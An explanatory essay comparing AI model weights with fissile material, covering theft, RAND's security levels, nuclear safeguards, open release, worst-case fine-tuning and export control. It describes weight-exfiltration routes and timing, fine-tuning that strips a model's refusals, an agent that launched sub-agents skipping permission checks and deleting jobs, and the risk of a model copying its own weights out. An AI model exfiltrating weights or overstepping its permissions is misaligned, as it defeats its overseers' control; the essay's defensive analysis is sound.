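# Model Weights as the Fissile Material of AI: Theft, Open Release and Export Control

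## What the comparison between weights and fissile material claims

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, ends up with after training. The program turns text or images into numbers, multiplies them by the weights and adds the results through many layers, then turns the final numbers into an answer. The weights start out close to random, and training adjusts them over a huge quantity of data until the answers improve. By the end they encode nearly everything the model can do. They are stored as a file, and a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware and software can run the model, and change it, without the developer's help or knowledge.

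Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more states and to terrorists. It works largely by controlling fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The main kinds are plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is uranium containing at least 20% of the isotope U-235. Some analysts propose treating the weights of the most capable AI models similarly, by guarding them against theft, thinking hard before publishing them, and licensing their transfer abroad. Supporters of this comparison disagree about which part of AI corresponds to the uranium.

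### Why nuclear controls centre on material

The basic principles of a fission bomb have been public for decades, and the hard part is getting the material. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% U-235, and raising that share to weapons grade takes large numbers of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, but recovering it requires reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from the intensely radioactive spent fuel. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, draw on historical studies to argue that design information alone is often not enough to get a bomb.

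The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants for signs of diversion to weapons, has estimated how long a state would need to make a weapon's nuclear components if it had already built and tested everything else. It would need about 7 to 10 days starting from plutonium or HEU metal, one to three months from spent fuel, and three to twelve months from uranium below 20% enrichment.

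Inspectors plan their work around the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of contained U-235 for highly enriched uranium (about 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment). These figures allow for manufacturing losses and are not critical masses. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that they are also not the minimum for a bomb, since the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA halved its figure, it would need about twice as many inspections, which its member states would have to pay for, so the number is partly political.

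### Balancing the books

Material accountancy means measuring nuclear material and balancing the books to detect whether any is missing. A plant takes a physical inventory at the start and end of a period and works out

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A hypothetical plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 790 kg. According to its records, 110 kg should remain. The measured inventory is 102 kg, so 8 kg is unaccounted for, which is one significant quantity.

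The gap could come from theft or from measurement error. If the plant handled only sealed items that staff could count, there should be no gap, and any would need explaining. But plutonium in solutions and powders has to be measured, and the IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1% in closing the balance at reprocessing plants. For 800 kg of plutonium, that is 8 kg, so a plant from which nothing was stolen could easily show the same gap.

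An inspector needs a much larger gap to be confident of a theft. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives a formula the agency once used for the smallest loss that accountancy could be expected to detect. It multiplies the throughput by the relative uncertainty and by 3.29, a factor that corresponds to 95% confidence and a 5% rate of false alarms. The formula gives 26 kg for the invented plant, which is over three significant quantities. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated 246 kg, or more than thirty significant quantities, for Japan's very large Rokkasho reprocessing plant.

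Real gaps of this sort have taken years to resolve. By 1994, 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at a fuel fabrication plant in Tokai-mura, Japan, probably because powder had stuck inside the equipment. The operator spent $100 million replacing and cleaning out equipment before it could announce in late 1996 that the figure was below 10 kg. Still, material accounting does detect some losses. Lyman also describes a pipe leak at Britain's Thorp plant that released solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The first sign of the leak was an anomaly in the accounts in March 2005, about eight months after it began.

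The same equation can be applied to weights. If a developer starts the year with three copies of a model, receives none, ships none and counts three at the end, the result is 3 + 0 − 0 − 3 = 0. Files can be counted exactly, so there is no measurement error. But a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and the result is still zero after the theft. Better measurement cannot help because nothing is missing.

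Records of who read the weights file and how much data left the building could reveal the theft. Such records correspond to physical protection in nuclear security (guards, barriers, access rules and response forces) rather than to accountancy. Police can end the danger from stolen plutonium by seizing it, but they can't know whether a stolen drive they seize held the only copy of the weights. A few kilograms of plutonium make a bomb or two, whereas a thief with the weights can run as many copies of the model as the available chips allow.

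### Where the weights fit

Argüello (2025) makes the comparison most directly in *Safety is not Enough*, where she calls model weights the "fissile core" of AI. She chairs NPSGLOBAL, a nonproliferation foundation in Buenos Aires. She argues that bomb blueprints have existed for decades, but what mattered was who could get the material. In her view, weights are what needs protecting in AI because they concentrate the data and computation. She concedes that weights are "non-scarce and trivially copyable", which undermines the usual idea of custody, and she offers the nuclear case as a warning, not a template.

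That concession greatly weakens her comparison, because scarcity is why controls on fissile material work. Without scarcity, the comparison still helps explain why weights are valuable, since they, like plutonium, are the product of the expensive step, but it is much less useful for predicting which controls would succeed.

Sastry and colleagues compare the production of enriched uranium with the production of a trained model. Uranium ore becomes a concentrate called yellowcake, which is enriched into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. Similarly, raw materials become chips, and training on those chips produces a model below or above some level of capability. The trained model therefore corresponds to the enriched uranium. But the controls they discuss apply mostly a step earlier, to the chips. They liken the chips to centrifuges and the data centre to an enrichment plant.

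They find "no obvious parallels" in nuclear proliferation to the release of weights. Someone who reads a published bomb design still needs the fissile material, but someone with moderate machine-learning skill who downloads published weights can skip the training run, which required the scarce chips, and run the model with far less computing power. Weights are the product of the hard step and can be copied as easily as a blueprint, a combination that nothing in the nuclear world has.

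*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats advanced chips like enriched uranium, to be controlled through licences, records of each chip's location, and inspections. It places weights under information security, alongside research ideas. The precedents for this are weapon designs and protocols for making pathogens, which states protect partly by vetting the people who know them. This approach handles the copying problem best, since nobody expects to count the copies of a secret. But it understates how much a thief gains, because someone who steals a bomb design is still far from having a bomb, while someone who steals weights has a working model as soon as they find the hardware to run it.

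The most useful version of the comparison depends on whom one is trying to stop. A government that wants to train its own frontier model needs chips in bulk, though stolen weights would give it a shortcut. A small group that could never afford the training run needs only the weights and enough chips to run them. The weights are the bottleneck for that group, as plutonium is for a would-be bomb-maker.

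### Does the analogy hold?

Part of the case for looking to nuclear history is the record of nuclear controls. Sastry and colleagues think the nuclear regime deserves some of the credit for a low rate of proliferation and for the absence of any nuclear terrorism in nearly eighty years, though they note that North Korea built up its arsenal partly through illegal supply networks. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on the nuclear domain for lessons about AI, and found that many of the uses they make of it don't require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence, or study failures such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. On one reading, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like a way to lock in American dominance. Other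 researchers cite such plans to show that governments have seriously considered radical options before.

This is a fair defence of the analogy as a way of thinking. It gives less support to the proposal to control weights as states control plutonium, because applying a policy from one domain to another requires the two to be alike in the ways that made the policy work.

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a guest essay published by AI Frontiers in June 2025, rejects the comparison partly because AI is general-purpose. Nuclear technology provides less than a tenth of the world's energy and its most consequential application is weapons, while AI has uses in nearly every sector. Klyman and Piliero (2024) make a more specific version of this objection in *AI and the A-bomb*. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing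 spent fuel, and the United States relies on that line in its cooperation arrangements with nearly 50 countries. No comparable line separates a model that helps chemists find drugs from one that helps a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

The line between civil and military nuclear technology is less clear than critics of the comparison suggest. They describe reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose, yet Rokkasho and Thorp are civil reprocessing plants. A better answer to their objection is to control only models above some threshold, much as the IAEA separates uranium at 20% enrichment. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an international ban on releasing the weights of models that match an expert virologist, which would leave most models alone. But a laboratory can measure enrichment, whereas assessing a model's capability depends on test results and judgement. A model above the threshold would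 also be as useful to vaccine researchers as to anyone else. The objection therefore shows that control has drawbacks, but not that it is impossible.

The essay's deeper argument is that AI has no input as excludable as plutonium or enriched uranium. A good is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. Few places produce these nuclear materials, so suppliers can refuse to sell, and AI Frontiers describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel. Chips are AI's closest equivalent, but there are already reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips into China.

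Smuggling alone does not rule out comparing chips with fissile material, because nuclear controls leak too. By one measure, chips are easier to control. Sastry and colleagues report that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control, while some steps in chip production depend on a single company. That advantage may not last. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, accepts that access to computing power can be restricted in a way that access to trained models cannot, but reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights on machines spread across continents. If that method keeps scaling, he argues, large training runs could stop being physically visible within a decade.

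Weights need a separate answer. Sastry and colleagues class trained models as non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and as hard to restrict. Those are different properties, and the second depends on what the developer does. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an interface is excluding everybody else from them. Unpublished weights are excludable for as long as they stay secret. (Strictly, the essay is about inputs and weights are an output, but a control on weights needs only the weights to be excludable.)

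Secrecy is a weaker form of exclusion than a cartel, however, and it can fail all at once. One leaked file can supply everyone, whereas a theft of 25 kg of U-235 leaves the rest of the world's stock where it was. How long the weights stay secret also depends on who is trying to steal them, and the research organisation RAND defines five security levels by type of attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues propose defences strong enough to stop well-resourced terrorists and disloyal insiders, but consider it implausible to keep out a superpower. Secrecy also protects only one model. Controls on fissile material constrain every would-be bomb builder because every fission bomb needs it, but a rival with enough chips can train a comparable model without the secret weights.

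The remaining objection is that nuclear weapons and AI provide strategic value differently. Even a crude, old nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, so what matters is whether the state has one. The value of AI rises gradually with performance, according to an AI Frontiers essay, and that seems right for most present uses. The essay allows a possible exception for superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, which might give its creator a lasting lead, but it calls the concept ambiguous and unproven. Hendrycks and colleagues build much of their strategy on that exception. They imagine a state using such a system to locate every hidden missile launcher and submarine, leaving its rivals unable to retaliate. The objection still stands for anyone who doubts this forecast.

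A more modest reply doesn't depend on superintelligence. A model's value can rise gradually overall while its usefulness for a particular harm jumps at some point. A group with no trained virologist gains little from a model that gets pathogen work slightly wrong, and perhaps a great deal from one that gets it right. Where that jump occurs and how steep it is are empirical questions, and in mid-2025 AI Frontiers considered it uncertain whether such risks were real or hypothetical.

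The gradual value of AI also affects how long a control has to last. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so plutonium made in 1945 could still be used in a bomb. Weights lose their strategic edge as newer models overtake them, so keeping them secret for a year or two may deny a rival state most of what it wanted. Their capacity for harm fades more slowly. A model that could help someone make a pathogen when it was new can still do so years later, unless defences have improved.

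## Guarding closed weights against theft

Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights private, so they have to protect them from thieves, who range from hobbyists to the intelligence services of large states. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND sorted these thieves into five classes and worked out what it would take to stop each. The resulting security levels, SL1 to SL5, have become the usual measure of how well a developer protects its models. Nuclear operators work under an older system of guards, threat assessments and treaties, in which governments do much of what AI companies now do themselves.

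### Why weights, and how RAND rated the attacks

RAND's first argument for concentrating on weights is that stealing them spares a thief the cost of training a model. It cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model in 2024, by contrast, cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), but the weights may reveal the architecture.

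Weights are also easier to guard than architectures or training data. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and developers gather much of their training data from public sources, but weights can take up a terabyte, which is far too much to memorise. Few of the staff who use a model need to read the full file, so a developer can give the rest an interface that returns the model's answers and makes the weights hard to copy.

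The RAND team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, and listed 38 methods of attack in nine categories. The methods include stolen passwords, software flaws, bribery, extortion, compromised suppliers, eavesdropping and armed break-ins. The team included a method if it found a real attack that had used it or, failing that, if enough experts vouched for it.

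The experts then rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each rating is the estimated chance that one operation would bring the attacker closer to the weights of an average technology company with only basic defences. RAND generally assigned the defence against a method to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on it. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for states, so a company that plans only for criminals may not have considered them.

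These ratings are judgements, and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but much less about physical intrusion, human spies and state attackers. The upper levels depend on the disputed ratings. RAND suspects that the ratings tend to be too low, because many of its national security interviewees said that the public never learns of most of the top state attacks.

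### What each level requires

Each level includes all the defences of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the defences it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login; a log of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic or moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; hardware security keys; outside security reviews |
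| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant interfaces; approval by several people for sensitive access; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Output limits enforced by hardware; encryption of weights while in use; four independent layers |
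| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Storage on a completely isolated network; protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material; eight independent layers |

SL3 is the first level with defences against insiders, who are among the biggest risks to a company at SL2. Some of the interviewees thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

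At SL4 the developer can't rely on software for the critical protections and has to build them into hardware, because RAND assumes that a state has a large stock of zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. States also reuse their tools, so an estimate of what an attack would cost to develop from scratch is too high for a state that developed the tools years ago.

A limit on output rate can slow the theft of weights while still letting the model serve users. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy out a terabyte of weights in about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it would take about 93 days, which gives the defender a fair chance to notice. The model's answers are much smaller. If a token takes up four bytes, 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens a second, enough to serve some 600 people at 50 tokens a second each.

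RAND's experts argued heatedly about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some considered the limit extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use. Each view makes sense for some systems. A research cluster with a few hundred users could work within a limit of 1 megabit per second, but a service that streams answers to a million people at once needs about 1.6 gigabits per second. A thief who used all of that capacity could copy a terabyte of weights in under an hour and a half. Splitting the service across many sites, each with its own limit, would help as long as the thief had not breached them all. Thieves can also shrink the file first by rounding each weight to fewer bits, though this somewhat reduces the model's quality.

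RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". It defines SL1 to SL4 as "likely" to stop the attackers each level is meant for, but says only that a developer at SL5 could "plausibly" claim to do so. Reaching SL5 would require redesigning data centres, accepting outages rather than connecting outside equipment to fix a fault, and probably getting help from national security agencies. Some of this would take years.

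The main obstacle is that customers need to use the model over the internet, while RAND's isolated network works only for weights in storage. For models in use, RAND recommends developing a hardware security module that can run AI models. Existing modules are tamper-resistant devices that use secret keys without revealing them. Some of the interviewees doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, while others thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker.

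### How states protect nuclear material

The IAEA's recommendations on physical protection (INFCIRC/225) sort nuclear material by how useful it is for making a bomb. Category I, the highest, starts at 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium. Operators should keep this material in a guarded inner area, search people and vehicles entering or leaving, and let nobody work with it alone. Smaller amounts fall into Categories II and III, which have lighter rules. The plutonium threshold is a quarter of the 8 kg that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity, so a thief targeting sites that each held just under 2 kg would have to empty at least five to collect that much. Model weights offer no such margin, because a thief needs only one copy.

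Operators may protect intensely radioactive spent fuel at one security category lower than its contents would otherwise require, because the radiation would injure or kill anyone who tried to carry it off. An output limit protects weights in a similar but weaker way, by making them slow to move.

The state also writes a design basis threat, which describes the attackers that a site's defences must defeat, including their numbers, weapons, training and any help from inside. Officials draw on intelligence to write it and keep the details secret. It also has an upper limit. American rules don't require the owner of a nuclear reactor to defend it against an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government, because that is the job of the armed forces. To meet SL4 or SL5, however, a private company must defend against foreign governments largely by itself. The nuclear division of labour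 suggests that a developer should not have to do this alone, though soldiers could not simply take over the task, since the company may not know that an attack is under way.

RAND's scale grades attackers but not models. It has no equivalent of Category I that would require SL4 protection for models with certain abilities. RAND left this out deliberately. Its levels link defences to the results they are likely to achieve, and somebody else has to decide which result a given model needs.

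The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980, obliges states to protect civil material in international transport and to prosecute or extradite those who steal it. A 2005 amendment extends the duty of protection to nuclear facilities and to civil material in domestic use, storage and transport. INFCIRC/225 is only advice, but many states write its contents into national law, and the United States makes comparable protection a condition of its nuclear cooperation agreements.

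### The Nuclear Security Summits

By 2010 the amendment was still far short of the ratifications it needed. That April, Barack Obama hosted 47 countries in Washington to pursue his aim of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. Summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Their communiqués had no legal force. Much of the progress came from pledges by individual governments, which diplomats called "house gifts", and from joint promises by groups of countries. Leaders knew they would meet again in two years and have to report on what they had done.

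Many of them kept their promises. Obama said at the last summit that the effort had removed or secured all the HEU and plutonium at more than 50 facilities in 30 countries. The material totaled over 3.8 tons, enough for more than 150 weapons. Ukraine shipped out the last of its HEU in 2012, and Japan sent the United States more than 500 kg of HEU and plutonium from a single research facility. The amendment took effect in May 2016, five weeks after the last summit and nearly eleven years after states adopted it.

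Russia, which has the world's largest stock of HEU, attended the first three summits and boycotted the fourth. It objected that the host country had too much control over a process that belonged with the IAEA. Relations with Washington had also collapsed after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The summits had never dealt with most of the world's weapons-usable material, because that material is in military stocks that the convention doesn't cover.

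The leaders' meetings ended in 2016, but the highly enriched uranium that countries gave up is still gone and the amended treaty still binds its parties. A contact group of officials continued the diplomatic work. In The Hague, 35 countries had pledged to meet the intent of the IAEA's recommendations and to host outside reviews. The pledge remained open to others, and China and India later joined.

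A summit on AI security could copy the pledges made at the nuclear security summits more easily than the removals of nuclear material. Officials could watch a shipment of highly enriched uranium leave Ukraine and know that the country had less of it. They have no comparable way to confirm that a company has deleted its spare copies of a model.

### Who decides, who pays and who checks

AI developers mostly choose for themselves which attackers to plan for. In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, amended a footnote in its safety policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard must protect against. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days after the amendment, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the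 change, but a nuclear operator could not have rewritten its own design basis threat, which defines the attackers it must plan for, a week before starting up a reactor.

Civil nuclear operators generally pay for their own guards, but their domestic competitors face the same rules, and police or soldiers provide backup. The United States also paid for much of the removal of other countries' highly enriched uranium. By contrast, an AI company bears nearly the whole cost of its security, and a rival that spends less can release its next model sooner. Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race* reports that Anthropic acknowledged this pressure when it weakened its safety commitments in 2026.

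IAEA inspectors check a nuclear plant's records of its nuclear material, while national regulators check its guards and fences. The agency sends security advisers only to states that invite them. The American regulator stages mock attacks on each nuclear power plant at least once every three years. Official oversight can still fail badly. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other activists cut through the fences of a government site in Tennessee and reached the wall of the building that stores much of the country's highly enriched uranium.

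AI companies largely arrange their own checks. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is independent of the company's management, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and California requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. Neither law specifies an attacker that the defences must stop. Company policies are more specific, but the companies can change them. Anthropic describes its published security goals as "no hard commitments", according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's policy names SL4 in its recommendations for the industry, as Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

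### Where the leading developers stood in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3. Reuters said it could not verify the report in *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, published by The Jerusalem Post. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were not even fully at SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*.

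The objection is reasonable for SL3, since an outsider can hardly judge whether a company enforces two-person approval. It matters much less for states, because Anthropic had already conceded that point. In its August 2026 risk report, the company limits its protections to cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-days, and adds that no frontier developer could stop them. RAND expects SL3 to handle insiders, so a standard that excludes the sophisticated ones may fall short of SL3 even as written.

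A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the ten controls Anthropic described, including limits on outgoing bandwidth and two-person approval for access to weights. The public version redacts caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six.

Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent. New computing capacity is being added at providers whose security varies, so there are more places to defend, whereas the nuclear summits worked by reducing the number of sites that held HEU. The company also argues that stealing weights will become more attractive if stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make it harder to extract a model's abilities by querying it.

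An incident from April 2026 shows how much worse a theft of weights would be than a theft of access. Contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of the model's hacking ability. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody had reached the weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have cut them off.

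AI is also changing who can attack. RAND warned that its 2024 ratings could shift. In September 2026 a bug-hunting effort used Claude to break into ChatGPT (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*). The New York Times reported in December that hackers with suspected ties to China had used an AI tool called Artex to get into sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. If such tools give criminals some of the abilities of states, a company could slip from SL3 to SL2 even if it kept all its defences. The breach of those networks also shows how difficult SL5 would be to reach, since it requires protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material.

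Unlike plutonium, a model may itself become an insider threat. Anthropic's report describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, outside the company's monitoring. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake, and staff noticed only because the jobs had disappeared. If the agent had copied a file instead, nothing would have been missing to alert them. The report also rates the risk of a model deliberately copying its own weights out of the company as low, but Mowshowitz was not persuaded that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from doing so.

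### Secrets that could replace the weights

Even if the weights were perfectly protected, a rival could still steal algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these insights. It cites evidence that between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, two years of insights amount to three halvings, so a rival who stole them could match a model's performance using an eighth of the computing power.

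Insights are much harder to protect than weights. They are in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and someone may be able to explain an important one in a short conversation, so limiting output rate does not prevent their theft. Hackers who accessed an OpenAI staff forum in early 2023 stole details about the design of its technology, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), though they are not believed to have accessed its training data or algorithms.

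Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 methods of attack and define five insight security levels, one for each of the five classes of attacker. The experts they consulted rated human routes, such as careless talk at conferences, as highly feasible for every class, including amateurs. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person and system only the knowledge they need. The lower levels resemble ordinary good practice. At the upper two, a company might have to put researchers in shielded facilities, vet them to government standards and restrict their travel and communications. Such measures would seriously hamper research, because researchers in the field make progress by talking to each other.

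Stolen training insights are of little use to a small group, because it could not afford the training run. A state or large company with plenty of chips might prefer them to the weights, because a good training technique can improve every model it trains afterwards, while stolen weights fall behind as newer models come out.

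## Releasing weights to the public

A developer that publishes a model's weights chooses to give them to everybody, whereas a thief who copies them may pass them to a single government or gang. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes how users can then fine-tune the published model, which means training it further on their own data, for far less than the original training cost. They might teach it a new language or remove its safeguards, and they can then share the altered version.

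Once the weights are public, the developer can't see what users do, ban any of them or withdraw the model. Removing the files from a hosting site does little, because people who already have them can share them elsewhere. The French company Mistral released one model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central operator who could remove the files. Users of closed models also get round safeguards by wording their requests cleverly, but the developer can then fix the weakness and close accounts.

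### From the LLaMA leak to the NTIA report

Meta discovered in 2023 how hard it is to share weights with only some people. In February it announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered them to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but the files kept circulating.

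That July Meta let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2, and use it commercially. A year later it published Llama 3.1, whose largest model had 405 billion weights. Meta's licences forbid some uses, including military ones, but they deter only people who fear being sued. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes despite this ban. It also notes that Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025 without publishing an assessment of them against its own safety framework.

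President Biden requested the NTIA report in an October 2023 executive order, and the agency received 332 public comments. It judged open releases by their marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, the internet and other tools already allow. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds little risk if a dozen websites do the same. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, measure how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, and prepare to restrict access if necessary. The Diffusion Rule, an export regulation of January 2025, likewise exempted published weights.

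NTIA recognised that waiting for evidence is risky because proof of a dangerous capability might arrive only after somebody had released a model that had it. A regulator can order a recall of most products, but not of released weights.

### Measuring the worst case

Attackers can modify a model once its weights are public. Developers used to estimate the danger of an open release by checking how often the model refused harmful requests, which tests only the unmodified version. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as possible, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

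"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumes a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain a published model but not build one from scratch. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI first trained its gpt-oss model to comply with harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero with little loss of ability. OpenAI then trained it further in biology, with a web browser, and in hacking.

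On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than the company's closed model o3 on one test and lower on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, a leading Chinese open model. The extra training in hacking made little difference. Every version scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

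OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, before release, the company asked whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI answered no to both questions.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model, gpt-oss, so the study probably overstates how much it added to attackers' abilities and understates what they could already do with competing models. The training data was limited, and some scores had margins of error of several points. The hacking result is also less reassuring now, because most of the failures came from poor general skills, such as managing time and using tools, and newer models are much better at both.

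They also warn against relying on marginal risk alone. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous biology, and experts agree that 70 would be unacceptable. Ten developers then release models in turn, each scoring three points higher than the last. Each developer can truthfully say that its release added little, but the tenth model scores 70. A government that uses the marginal test therefore also needs an absolute limit.

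### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

Safeguards added at the end of training rarely survive more than a few hundred steps of further training, apparently because they hide knowledge without removing it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning it. They screened the training text for material related to biological weapons and trained models of 6.9 billion weights with and without the flagged documents. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main phase of training, and screening used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

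The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions used as harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, they did much worse, and in one format they did no better than chance. Retraining them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text restored little of the knowledge. Earlier safeguards had failed against attacks less than a tenth as long.

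However, a filtered model could still answer a question when given a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied passages together. The retraining attack was also small, taking 17 hours on two chips, or roughly $100 worth of rented computing, whereas the attacker in OpenAI's study had at least $1 million worth. Because the models were small and lightly trained, the results don't show whether a much larger one could work out the missing facts from the biology it was allowed to learn.

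Milder filtering of training data may have no effect. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model trained without that reduction.

Filtering is meant to keep a model's useful functions while removing what a weapon-maker needs, and nuclear states have tried to do the same with research reactors. From the 1950s the United States supplied many of these reactors with highly enriched uranium. Since 1978 it has helped operators switch to fuel enriched to less than 20%, which supports most of the same research but is not practical bomb material.

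Low-enriched uranium and filtered models also pose a similar danger. Enriching natural uranium to just under 20% takes about nine-tenths of the work of reaching weapons grade, so fuel at that level would give anyone with centrifuges a long head start. A filtered model likewise contains the product of nearly all the expensive training. To add what is missing, an attacker may need only some documents and a few rented chips, whereas finishing the enrichment requires centrifuges, which suppliers control and inspectors look for.

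A developer that learns to filter its training data can't replace the unfiltered models it has already published, whereas reactor operators can ship their old fuel back to the country that supplied it. Filtering is also probably better at keeping facts out of a model than skills. Hacking, for example, draws on general programming ability, which no developer would want to remove.

### Open models in 2026

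By 2026 most of the leading open-weight models were Chinese, while the leading American companies kept their best models closed. DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen series dominate the use of open weights worldwide, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models on 70 short tasks and several simulated network attacks. One of the attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched a closed model from February on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the 32-step attack. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

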